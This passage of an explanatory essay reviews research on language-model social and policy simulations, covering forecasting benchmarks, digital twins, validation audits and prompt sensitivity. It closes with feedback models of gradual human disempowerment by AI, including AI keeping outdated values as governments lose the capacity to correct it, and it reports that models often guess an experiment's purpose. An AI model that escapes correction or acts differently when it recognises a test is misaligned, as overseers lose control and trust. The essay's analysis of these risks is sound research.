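| The policy's name and summary | 0.80 |
| Name, summary and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |

The rule in the second row is hard to beat because legislatures differ in how often they pass bills. Only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in recent US Congresses became law, so predicting that every such bill will fail is nearly always right. The language model did worse than the rule until it also received the preceding events, and then it did only slightly better.

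Even the 0.80 may be too high, because the summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills. When two newer models were given only the titles of 329 US bills, they scored 0.51 and 0.55. These bills are a different sample, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that the models are poor at predicting which bills Congress will pass.

### One prompt or many agents?

The forecasts of who gains and who loses are better. Le and colleagues also compared a single prompt with a group of agents given the same information, a comparison most simulations lack. With the single prompt, the language model reads about the policy and all the actors, then predicts the effect on each. In the group, each actor has its own agent, which answers only for that actor. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "helped" and "harmed".

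| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 0.39 |
| One prompt for all actors | 0.77 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see one another's answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |

Simulating the actors separately made the forecast worse. Le and colleagues explain that gains and losses are relative, since a rule that restricts online platforms may benefit their customers and regulators. An agent that considers only its own actor's interests misses this. The agents also classified their own actors as affected far too often, although the average policy affected only about five of the 34 kinds of actor.

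The system was much worse at predicting what actors would do. Le and colleagues gave two models a list of 15 public actions, such as suing, lobbying and complying, and compared their choices with what the actors did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.13 and 0.15 without an actor's history, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". With the history, the best score was 0.25. A simulation of politics consists mostly of such actions, so a correct forecast of who gains doesn't show that the simulated events before that outcome are realistic.

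The agents' conversations also look odd. In one run on the chip restrictions, ten agents sent 270 messages to persuade or recruit one another, and nobody changed position. Le and colleagues conclude that material interests limit persuasion. But AgentSociety's agents were easily persuaded, so how stubborn simulated people are may depend mainly on how the researchers set up the debate. In another experiment, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions over the same restrictions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

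### What the model already knew

Le and colleagues mainly used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because its training data officially ended in September 2021, well before the test policies. To check whether later outcomes had leaked into that data, they asked it about six outcomes from 2023 or later, and it answered four correctly. Either the training data ran later than stated or some answers were easy to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, answered all six correctly.

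A small Qwen model answered direct questions correctly about only one of the six, yet it reproduced most of the later events when the researchers tested it another way. A model's failure to answer direct questions is therefore weak evidence that the outcome was not in its training data.

Forecasting outcomes that haven't happened yet is the only reliable way to rule out leakage. Le and colleagues have recorded forecasts for 68 pending bills, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This will test their forecasts of whether the bills are adopted, but the effects of any new laws will take longer to appear.

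### Ten simulated residents of the Emirates

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, predicted how people would behave under a policy rather than whether a bill would pass. Their "social digital twin" uses only ten personas to represent the whole population of the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than individual interviewees.

Each prompt gives a persona's details, the date, and a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the government's rules were. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, returns six probabilities, such as the probability that the person goes to work. The program averages these over the ten personas and converts the averages into forecasts of Google's data on people's movements:

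forecast = α × average probability + β

The forecast is a percentage change from before the pandemic. If the average probability of going to work is 0.5, α is 100 and β is −80, the forecast is 100 × 0.5 − 80 = −30, or 30% less workplace activity than before the pandemic. Each of the six categories has its own α and β, which Koaik and colleagues fitted to data from April 2020 to March 2021. They used the next six months for validation and the data from October 2021 onwards for the test.

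They compared the twin with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Category | Gradient boosting | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
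| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average of all six | 32.5 | 25.8 |
| Average without workplaces | 24.9 | 29.4 |

The 21% improvement that Koaik and colleagues report is in the average error across all six categories. But the twin beat the statistical model in only three of them, and its average error was higher when workplaces are excluded. The statistical model's error of 70 points on workplaces suggests that it failed there, so beating it in that category is not very impressive. They also list a simpler baseline, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, but give no result for it.

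We also don't know how much the language model contributed. Without the fitted α and β, the average error was 78.3 points, so much of the accuracy came from the calibration. A useful test would replace the language model's answers in the formula with the government's strictness score. The same question remains open for HALE, the Salt Lake County simulation. The twin's test period was also not hidden from Gemini, which Google released years later, and the prompt states the date.

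The test was small, with ten personas on ten dates, but it used real data from a later period, which many policy simulators don't. *GPLab* (Zhang, Peng and Ren, 2026) presents a general simulator for social policy whose agents have bounded rationality, meaning that they decide with limited information and limited reasoning ability. In two policy cases, the agents' responses varied with the strength of the policy and between groups. Zhang and colleagues checked that agents behaved consistently with their personas and gave them "rationality scores" in five scenarios. A simulation could do well on both measures and still be wrong about what a policy did. High rationality scores could even be a bad sign if the real population is less rational.

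### Forecasting a level and forecasting an effect

Passing all these tests would show that a simulation can predict what people do under a policy. But a government usually wants to know the policy's effect, which is the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it.

In an invented example, a city offers unemployed people a retraining course and wants to know how many of them will have jobs a year later.

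| | With the course | Without the course | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 66% | 64% | +2 |
| Model A | 65% | 66% | −1 |
| Model B | 56% | 53% | +3 |

If the city runs the course, it will observe the 66%. Model A was off by one point and Model B by ten, so the city will trust Model A, even though Model A's forecasts imply that the course does harm. Model B's forecasts are far too pessimistic about the economy, but the error is almost the same in both columns, so it nearly cancels when one is subtracted from the other to estimate the course's effect. In the test on China's tax cut, the best spending forecast had the same problem as Model A's: it was close to the observed outcome but wrong about the policy's effect.

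The city can't observe the 64%, so it has to estimate that figure. The best way is to offer the course to a random half of the applicants. If that is impossible, the city can use a similar city for comparison or project earlier trends forward. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses projections to study five policy changes affecting crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese platform Weibo. A statistical model projects what activity would have been without each change, and actual activity more than 20% above or below the projection counts as an increase or decrease. Language models and 12 human forecasters answer the same 40 questions about the direction of the effects. This is a fairer test of policy advice than forecasting activity alone, although the answers counted as correct depend on the accuracy of the projections.

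*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested simulations on climate-related experiments whose results were already known. Some language models' simulated answers looked as realistic as those from conventional statistical methods, but the models' errors in estimating effects were about twice as large. Choosing prompts that made the answers more realistic could make the effect estimates worse.

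*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the treatment groups alike on average. In a simulation, the researcher gives the same persona two different treatments, but the simulated person may not stay the same. A short persona leaves most of a person's characteristics open, and the language model fills them in from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. For example, a simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete if a health coach talks to him in technical terms, but someone less active if the coach speaks more generally, so the researcher would be comparing two different men.

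The same could happen with the retraining course. People who sign up for courses may be more ambitious than those who don't, and language models are trained on text about both groups. Telling the model that a persona is taking the course could therefore make the persona more ambitious, and the difference would look like an effect of the course.

As a simple check, Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated people about something the treatment can't change, such as their race. If 40% of them give a certain answer under one treatment and 50% under the other, the treatment has changed who is being simulated. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major families of language models. Adding persona details relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the problem, but adding less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

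A correct estimate of an effect may be less impressive than it looks, because many policies and messages do very little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for the collection of 70 survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it was statistically close to the human result, within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, whereas predicting no effect every time would have matched 72.

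GPT-4's predictions still contained some information about the treatments. They matched 16 effects that a prediction of zero would have missed, whereas a simulation that ignored the treatments would be expected to match only one or two of those. When Shao and colleagues scaled down the exaggerated predictions, the number of matches rose from 58 to 76. But the result shows why every such comparison should include a prediction of "no effect" as a baseline, just as forecasts about a bill in Congress should be compared with a prediction that it will fail.

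### Before a government uses one

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that ordinary accuracy tests don't work for policy simulations, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. This is too sweeping, since a randomised trial can estimate what would have happened, but the problem is serious for policies that a whole country adopts at once.

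Luo and colleagues also point out that accuracy would not make a simulation safe. A good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, or help a hostile government find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. The researchers therefore propose three conditions for using simulations in policy.

First, Luo and colleagues would not let simulations of marginalised groups play a significant role in decisions unless the developers had checked them against the groups' own accounts as well as historical data. Their reason is that past discrimination shaped the historical data. For example, if a city has long refused loans to residents of one district, a model fitted to its records may simulate those residents as not wanting to buy homes.

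They also want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and to be able to challenge the results. Residents could have helped with *Urban Dynamics*, whose model boundary left out families who moved away. Luo and colleagues would treat any disagreement between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation, but people can also be wrong about how they will respond to something new. Residents also know much less about how many strangers a housing programme will attract than about their own lives.

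The remaining condition is accountability. The public record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the organisation paying for it should not control its validation. Luo and colleagues also propose that developers publish "development and deployment reports" describing how the simulation was built and tested and where it succeeded or failed, and update them as governments use it. These reports would help researchers too, because outsiders can rarely find out today whether a simulation's advice turned out well.

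The best reply is the one Forrester gave HUD, that officials already rely on untested judgement. A minister doesn't have to consult the people affected before acting on a hunch, or publish how earlier hunches turned out. If a simulation is even slightly better than the hunch, strict conditions on its use could leave the public with worse decisions. Experts were too optimistic about the American basic income trial, which shows that human judgement is not hard to improve on. Vivalt concludes from more recent experiments that AI forecasts can help researchers and policymakers form expectations before they have results.

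The reply depends on simulations forecasting better than officials do. Governments could test this by having both forecast the same trials before the results are known. Vivalt's forecasts don't settle the question, because they involved no simulated people, and in *GPS-BENCH* a single prompt did better than a group of agents. An official who wants a second opinion may do better to ask a language model directly for a forecast than to use it to simulate a society.

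A simulation can also carry more authority than it deserves. A minister's hunch is recognisably an opinion, and opponents can argue with it. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulated figure enters the policy record, officials may treat it as established and calibrate later models against it, even if the modellers called it provisional. The conditions should therefore depend on what the government does with the result. If a simulated crowd gets stuck at an exit, event organisers can inspect the real exit, but if a simulation predicts that families will cope without a benefit, the government may only be able to check this by removing the benefit.

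## What happens when the simulations are rerun and audited

Researchers who can't wait for a policy's outcome can test a simulation by changing something in it, rerunning it and checking whether its conclusion holds. Critics did this with Forrester's city model in 1972, and one came to different housing recommendations. With language-model simulations, critics have far more to rerun. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that by 31 March 2026, a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for that year alone, and that validation has not kept up.

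### How modellers checked 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to imitate human behaviour. They found the studies through a database search in March 2025 and through other papers' reference lists. The sample includes Smallville and Dewberry Hollow. The table counts each study's main methods of validation, and a few studies had more than one.

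| Main method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 |
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or a language model | 12 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 |
| Comparison with an earlier model | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen of the 35 studies (43%) had only face validity, and 22 (63%) relied mainly on it. In some, a language model judged whether language-model agents were behaving plausibly, which is circular. Resemblance to a well-known pattern is also weak evidence, because the model may have seen the pattern in its training data.

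Comparisons with real data are better, but only if the data concern what the simulation is about. In a study of how a feed algorithm affects whom people follow, showing that the simulated posts read like real ones doesn't help much. Most of the 35 studies also reported only one run, so nobody can tell whether a second run would have ended differently. One person classified all the studies, so another reader might classify a few differently.

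*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a smaller review of 21 studies, found that most checked whether the agents' average behaviour matched people's, but fewer checked how much the agents' behaviour varied. In those that did, the agents usually varied less than people, as digital twins do.

Cost is one reason for the missing reruns. Larooij and Törnberg consider a small simulation in which 100 agents each act ten times per step for 100 steps. In June 2025, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, or about $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the better one (their review gives half a million, apparently by mistake).

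### Many rules, one curve

Agent-based modellers had trouble with validation long before language models. Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta reviewed the problem for economics in 2007. Modellers often choose agents' rules because the rules seem sensible. Several sets of rules may fit the same data equally well, as Epstein also warned.

Suppose a company's sales follow the Bass curve for the first five years, after which 104 of 1,000 people own the product. One model explains the sales by word of mouth. In another, nobody talks about the product, and people buy when its falling price reaches the most they are willing to pay. With a suitable distribution of those maximum prices, the second model produces exactly the same sales. But the two models predict different results if the company had given the product to 50 random people at the start.

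| Model | Owners after five years | Owners after five years, with the giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Word of mouth | 104 | 309 |
| Falling price | 104 | 149 |

The giveaway adds 205 owners in one model and 45 in the other, and the sales history can't tell the company which to believe.

With written rules, the company can at least see where the models differ and ask customers why they bought. A language model's rule can't be inspected, and every sentence of the prompt acts as another adjustable parameter. Larooij and Törnberg add that language models exaggerate stereotypes, give different answers to the same prompt, and may behave erratically in situations unlike anything in their training text. Such erratic behavior matters most when simulating policies nobody has tried.

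They argue that people have traditionally trusted agent-based models either because they are detailed and carefully calibrated to data or because, like Schelling's, they are simple enough for a reader to follow how the result comes about. Most language-model simulations are too poorly calibrated to earn trust the first way and too opaque to earn it the second. This is a strong objection to using them as explanations, but a forecast can be useful even if nobody understands the mechanism, provided it has passed an out-of-sample test.

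### Agents that recognise the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), revised in September 2026, is a much larger audit of 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym of six requirements. The percentages exclude studies that did not report enough to judge.

| Requirement | Meaning | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another or to surroundings that others have changed | 92.6% |
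| Memory | Agents retain and update what they learn | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't dictate the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with real data, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

To test whether language models are unaware of a study's purpose, the auditors gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to guess its purpose. The models were right 65.2% of the time, and about 84% of the time for studies of strategic games and social dilemmas. In a pilot with older models the figure was 50.8%, which suggests that more capable models are less naive subjects. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise could be due to the choice of papers. Models that can guess the purpose when asked also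 may not act on it during the experiment.

The same six models judged whether each study's instructions steered the agents unnecessarily. On average they flagged 50.6% of the studies, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. The models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations, partly because they tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions. The average is therefore a rough estimate, but some of the cases are blatant. One study of whether agents show confirmation bias towards fake news had told the agents that humans often do and instructed them to behave similarly.

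The auditors then reran five published experiments, first as designed and then with the faults removed.

| Experiment | Change | Original design | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Deleted the instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the story | 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | 61% of trios were "balanced" | 34% |
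| Message passed along a chain of 15 agents | Deleted the instruction to be accurate | Meaning mostly survived | Meaning faded faster |
| Following the crowd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents often switched to the majority's answer | They switched less, and sometimes hardly at all |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents became very popular | The same |

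The friends-and-enemies experiment tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend towards consistency. A trio is unbalanced only if one person is friends with two people who are enemies of each other. Five of the eight ways to label three pairs as friends or enemies are balanced, so labelling the pairs by coin toss would produce 62.5% balanced trios on average. The 61% in the original design was therefore hardly evidence for the theory.

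The 34% is more informative because it is well below chance. Agents who befriended two enemies usually noticed the conflict and stayed friends with both, which resembles the excessive agreeableness in Smallville. In the original design, agents often cited Heider's theory to explain their choices. When the auditors made each correction separately, hiding the theory lowered the balanced share by 26 percentage points and varying the agents' personalities lowered it by 14. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference.

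The auditors chose studies that had public code and broke at least one of the rules on steering and awareness, so four weakened or reversed results out of five is not a failure rate for the whole field. They also compared simulations with other simulations, so an effect that disappears shows that the original finding depended on the prompt, but people may still have the tendency. The corrected crowd experiment isn't obviously more realistic than the original, since online shoppers do see how many others chose a product.

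### The same persona as a paragraph and as a list

The PIMMUR auditors changed what the agents knew or were told to do. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also tested changes that should not matter. Its agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

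Ye and colleagues described the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, in plain prose, as a descriptive list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the players cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was in prose and 23.0% of the time when it was a list. The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. Figures marked † could be due to chance.

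| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0† | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7† | 13.8† | 1.0† |

A modeller who had tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that layout hardly matters.

Interaction often made the problem worse. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, and by 75 points when it played against another copy of itself. This is likely because one player's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round, so a small initial difference can grow. This growth is the "butterfly effect" of the title. It also appeared with Claude and Gemini, but with DeepSeek the switch had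 a slightly smaller effect when two agents played each other than when one played a simple program.

A second test used a social network of 100 users with fixed views on regulating AI. When GPT-5.2's personas changed from bullet points to prose, the agents chose the same type of action (such as posting or replying) 99.7% of the time. But they chose the same post to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time, and they engaged more often with users with opposing views. After 15 rounds, the network was clearly less divided by opinion, though someone reading the posts might have noticed nothing unusual.

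Audits can be unstable too. In a May 2026 paper on the same experiments, Ye and colleagues reported that a longer recommendation feed made GPT-5.2's network significantly more divided, and that a user's probability of being active in a round had no significant effect. In the October paper, the effect of activity was significant and the effect of feed length was not. The October analysis used a more sensitive test, comparing matched pairs of runs, which could explain the change for activity. The added sensitivity doesn't explain why the effect of feed length on their main measure of division fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

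Ye and colleagues propose a five-step audit. One could apply it to the claim that chronological feeds increase the influence of extreme users:

1. State the claim exactly.
2. List the choices that might affect it, and separate real social conditions (how divided the network is at the start) from matters of presentation (whether personas are in prose or bullet points).
3. Decide before running anything which choices to vary and what result would count against the claim.
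4. Report how much each change moved the outcome.
5. Narrow the claim to the conditions in which it held.

The claim may still be true of divided networks if it fails only in networks that start out united. But if it fails when the personas are written as bullet points, it probably reflects the language model more than social media.

A simulation could pass such an audit and still be inaccurate, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If all the older households in the Chinese credit simulation still refused both offers under every layout and wording, the result would be robust but almost certainly wrong.

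### Rules and language models side by side

A direct way to find out what language models add is to run the same simulation with and without them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, did this for ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's. In each pair of runs, the agents had the same information and possible actions, but the original rule made the decisions in one run and a language model made them in the other.

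The researchers scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of ten rule-based runs. A run in which every outcome was 10% off would score 0.9. Chance affects the rule-based runs too, so they averaged only 0.911. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. The language models did worst, relative to the rules, in a prisoner's dilemma tournament whose fixed strategies always give the same result, so any error lowered a model's score.

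This shows that a language model can stand in for a rule when the prompt contains the figures the rule uses. It doesn't show that people follow the rule, and Schelling's result was surely in the models' training data. The written rule gives the same answer with almost no computation. The language model is more interesting when it has information the rule can't use. When Zhang and colleagues described the neighbourhood in words and gave Schelling's residents moving costs and different levels of patience, the residents took 18 steps to settle instead of 12, but the neighbourhoods ended up just as segregated.

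A test on real census data from Chicago is harder to interpret. It measures segregation as the share of one group that would have to move to spread two groups evenly across the city. Zhang and colleagues started with the 2010 pattern, moved 15% of households at random, and let the simulated households relocate for 15 steps.

| | Black–White segregation | Asian–White segregation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 Census | 0.835 | 0.434 |
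| After the random moves | 0.716 | 0.423 |
| Language model decides | 0.782 | 0.435 |
| Schelling's rule, with the best available destination | 0.788 | – |
| A separate threshold for each group | 0.875 | Too high |
| A weighted score for each neighbourhood | 0.839 | Too high |

The weighted score came closest to the target on Black–White segregation, while the language model stayed almost exactly on target for Asian–White segregation, which the random moves had barely changed. The language model needed handwritten limits on how many households could move and where. Without them, segregation rose above the census figures. The researchers built the households from the same census, so the test shows whether the simulation can restore a pattern it was calibrated to, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

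The best evidence for language models in *SOCIOVERSE2* comes from experiments that some of the same researchers ran in 2024. They simulated 1,000 Twitter users during three American controversies (MeToo, abortion and Black Lives Matter). In some runs, rules controlled every user. In others, a language model controlled the 300 most influential and active users, and rules controlled the rest. Simulated opinion tracked real opinion more closely with the language model in all 15 combinations of rule and controversy. For MeToo, the best correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.724. The controversies were famous, so the language model may have learned about them in training, and it also had the users' old tweets, which the rules could not use. Even so, few simulations have been compared with both real data and a working alternative, as these were.

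Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, are more sceptical. They worked through what it would take to convert the Bass model to language-model agents, but only as a thought experiment. Their characters include Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it.

A step in the Bass model is usually a year, but a conversation takes minutes. Simulating every conversation in a year would be too expensive, so one conversation has to represent them all. Novy and Stony might use it to talk about the weather, so the modeller has to instruct them to discuss the product. If the modeller also tells Stony to buy the product once enough friends own it, the conversation becomes unnecessary. Without such a rule, Stony needs a memory of earlier years and a personality firm enough to resist one good anecdote but flexible enough to change over a decade. The modeller ends up with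 thousands of pages of dialogue and an adoption curve, but no p or q to adjust if the curve looks wrong.

Modellers can avoid some of these problems by leaving conversation out, as the Virginia Tech group did in Dewberry Hollow, but Itkin then reproduced that epidemic with a simple response curve. Ye and colleagues and the PIMMUR auditors changed prompts one element at a time and measured the results, so Zeng and colleagues go too far when they say that systematic experiments become almost impossible. But the experimenters could not say what a change in a prompt's layout represents in society, whereas a higher q represents stronger word of mouth. Zeng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are better suited to role play, training and discussions among stakeholders than to explaining how a society works.

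### Who knows what, and when

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that modellers pay too much attention to the agents and too little to their surroundings. Li and Tao want every simulation to specify who can act at each step, what each agent can see, how actions change the world, and what agents gain or lose from those actions. Many simulations leave some of this to the prompt or to the order in which the program happens to run the agents.

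A simulation can get a policy's effects wrong by assuming that everyone knows about the policy. Suppose a government introduces a benefit, 40% of eligible people hear about it, and half of those apply, so take-up is 20%. A simulation that announces the benefit in every agent's prompt would give 50%, even if each agent decided exactly as a real person would. EconAgent's modellers made this kind of assumption when they put news of the pandemic into every household's prompt.

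Li and Tao recommend keeping a record of these mechanisms that outsiders can inspect, changing one mechanism at a time, and reporting the range of results instead of a few selected runs. They reject the view that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies by themselves, which they attribute to a 2025 position paper by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues. The results in Chupilkin's simulated markets depended heavily on the trading rules, which supports Li and Tao's objection.

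Li and Tao rightly argue that leaving assumptions about the environment in the prompt doesn't remove them and only makes them harder to find. This answers the worry that writing down the environment brings back the rigid assumptions that language models were supposed to remove. An explicit mechanism can still be wrong. AgentSociety had explicit formulas for its economy and still produced implausibly low wages, but another researcher can at least look up the wage formula and correct it.

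### What defenders can reply

Older models have failed similar tests. Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in agent-based modelling, in which researchers could almost never reproduce published models and traced some findings to software bugs. The model in *Urban Dynamics* was also fragile. Sensitivity to assumptions alone is therefore not a fair reason to reject language-model simulations.

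The older models were sensitive to quantities a researcher can measure, such as how quickly houses decay, but no research on cities or markets can establish whether a persona should be a paragraph or a list. Agent-based modellers have also had decades to develop remedies. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) mentions one, pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to reproduce several different patterns at once, so that fewer wrong rules pass. The method also works on language models, as Michailidis and colleagues showed when they checked the social media personas on more than one measure.

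A better defence is that researchers can measure sensitivity and report it. Ye and colleagues point out that other sciences handle unstable results this way, and that exploratory studies need only a light audit. The cost is manageable if researchers vary one thing at a time. Ye and colleagues' audit scheme lists 13 kinds of choice. Testing one alternative for each, plus the original, with 30 runs apiece, takes 420 runs, or $2,100 at Larooij and Törnberg's lowest price. Testing every combination of these options would take 245,760 runs and cost $1.2 million. The smaller audit would still be much better than a single run, but it would miss cases in which two changes that are harmless alone matter together, and researchers would have to repeat it whenever they switched to a new language model.

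Real people also guess what experiments are about. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a study in which economics students were more likely than others to behave as economic theory predicts. People are sensitive to wording too, so a simulated population that never reacted to it would be unrealistic. Agents should react about as much as people do, which researchers can check by giving both the same two versions of a question. GPT-5.2's 19-point response to different descriptions of the game might meet that standard, because human players also read a description. The extra caution in Dewberry Hollow when "knows" became "learns" might meet it too.

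This defence doesn't cover the 75-point effect of the persona's layout, because real people have no equivalent of being written as a paragraph or a list. It is also weaker when agents guess the purpose of an experiment. Laboratory volunteers may try to please the researcher, but these agents represent voters, shoppers and patients going about their ordinary lives.

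## Feedback models of gradual disempowerment

Several researchers have tried to calculate how people might lose influence to AI. Like Forrester, they use equations for a few aggregate quantities instead of language-model agents. Most build on a hypothesis from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis had reached the mainstream press by October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

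### Why the economy and the state need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without human participation. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits how much harm it can do.

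If AI takes over the work, these systems could keep running without people. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because its rivals have. People might still live comfortably while most of the economy stopped responding to what they want. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs.

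In a simplified model in the paper, the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that people were keeping their influence.

Losses in one system can also spread to the others, for example when companies spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising. Trying to repair the damage can create a new weakness. If wages disappear, a government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work. A payment meant to protect people could eventually leave them with less influence, which is the paper's clearest candidate for a counterintuitive result. AgentSociety's basic income experiment could not have detected this loss of influence, because it measured spending and depression.

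### From taxes to votes

The tax argument forms a reinforcing loop with four links:

1. AI does more of the work, so more of the government's revenue comes from AI profits.
2. The government becomes less dependent on citizens' work and consent.
3. Ignoring citizens costs it less, so their representation weakens.
4. Citizens find it harder to win laws that protect their role in the economy, so AI takes over more of the work.

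The first link is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from company profits. If all workers withheld their taxes for a month, it would lose $6.7 billion. If AI shifted the tax base so that workers paid $20 billion and companies paid $80 billion, the same protest would cost it only $1.7 billion.

The evidence for the second and third links comes mainly from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong. They are fairly well off but have little say in government, so they are a better example of lost influence than of lost income.

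Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Representation therefore seems to behave like a stock that drains slowly, and taxes are only one of the flows affecting it. However, Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and workers. Neither example shows what would happen if a state needed none of them.

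### Sahoo's model of government

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) expresses a related loop in equations. Policy myopia is the habit of responding to visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible risks. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make crises seem more urgent. Governments move their experts from prevention to emergencies and leave more decisions to AI because it is faster. The experts lose practice or leave, so governments delegate still more. Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing the values that people gave it years earlier, and officials lose the ability to correct those values.

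The main equation describes C, the government's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U is 1 if the government leaves its capacity unused that year and 0 if it uses it. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so a government that delegates everything and stops using its own experts loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. A second equation, D = f(S, 1/C), completes the feedback loop by making delegation rise as capacity falls and as S, the strength of AI's pull on public attention, increases.

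Below some threshold of capacity, Sahoo argues, recovery is no longer feasible. The paper estimates when governments would cross it:

| Type of government | Years to the point of no return |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 15–20 |
| Registers for contesting AI decisions, and guaranteed attention to important problems | 25–35 |
| Separately funded institutions for prevention | 38 ± 5 |
| Full redesign, including decisions reserved for people | Beyond the usual policy horizon |

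The figure of 25–35 years comes from the paper's text, while its chart gives 25 ± 4 years. Sahoo concludes that standard mitigations delay the outcome without preventing it.

Nobody could reproduce these dates from the published equations, because the paper gives no formula for f and no value for the threshold. The dates depend heavily on the threshold. The next table shows how long a government would take to reach various thresholds if it lost the full 17% every year.

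| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Years to reach it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 5% | 17 |

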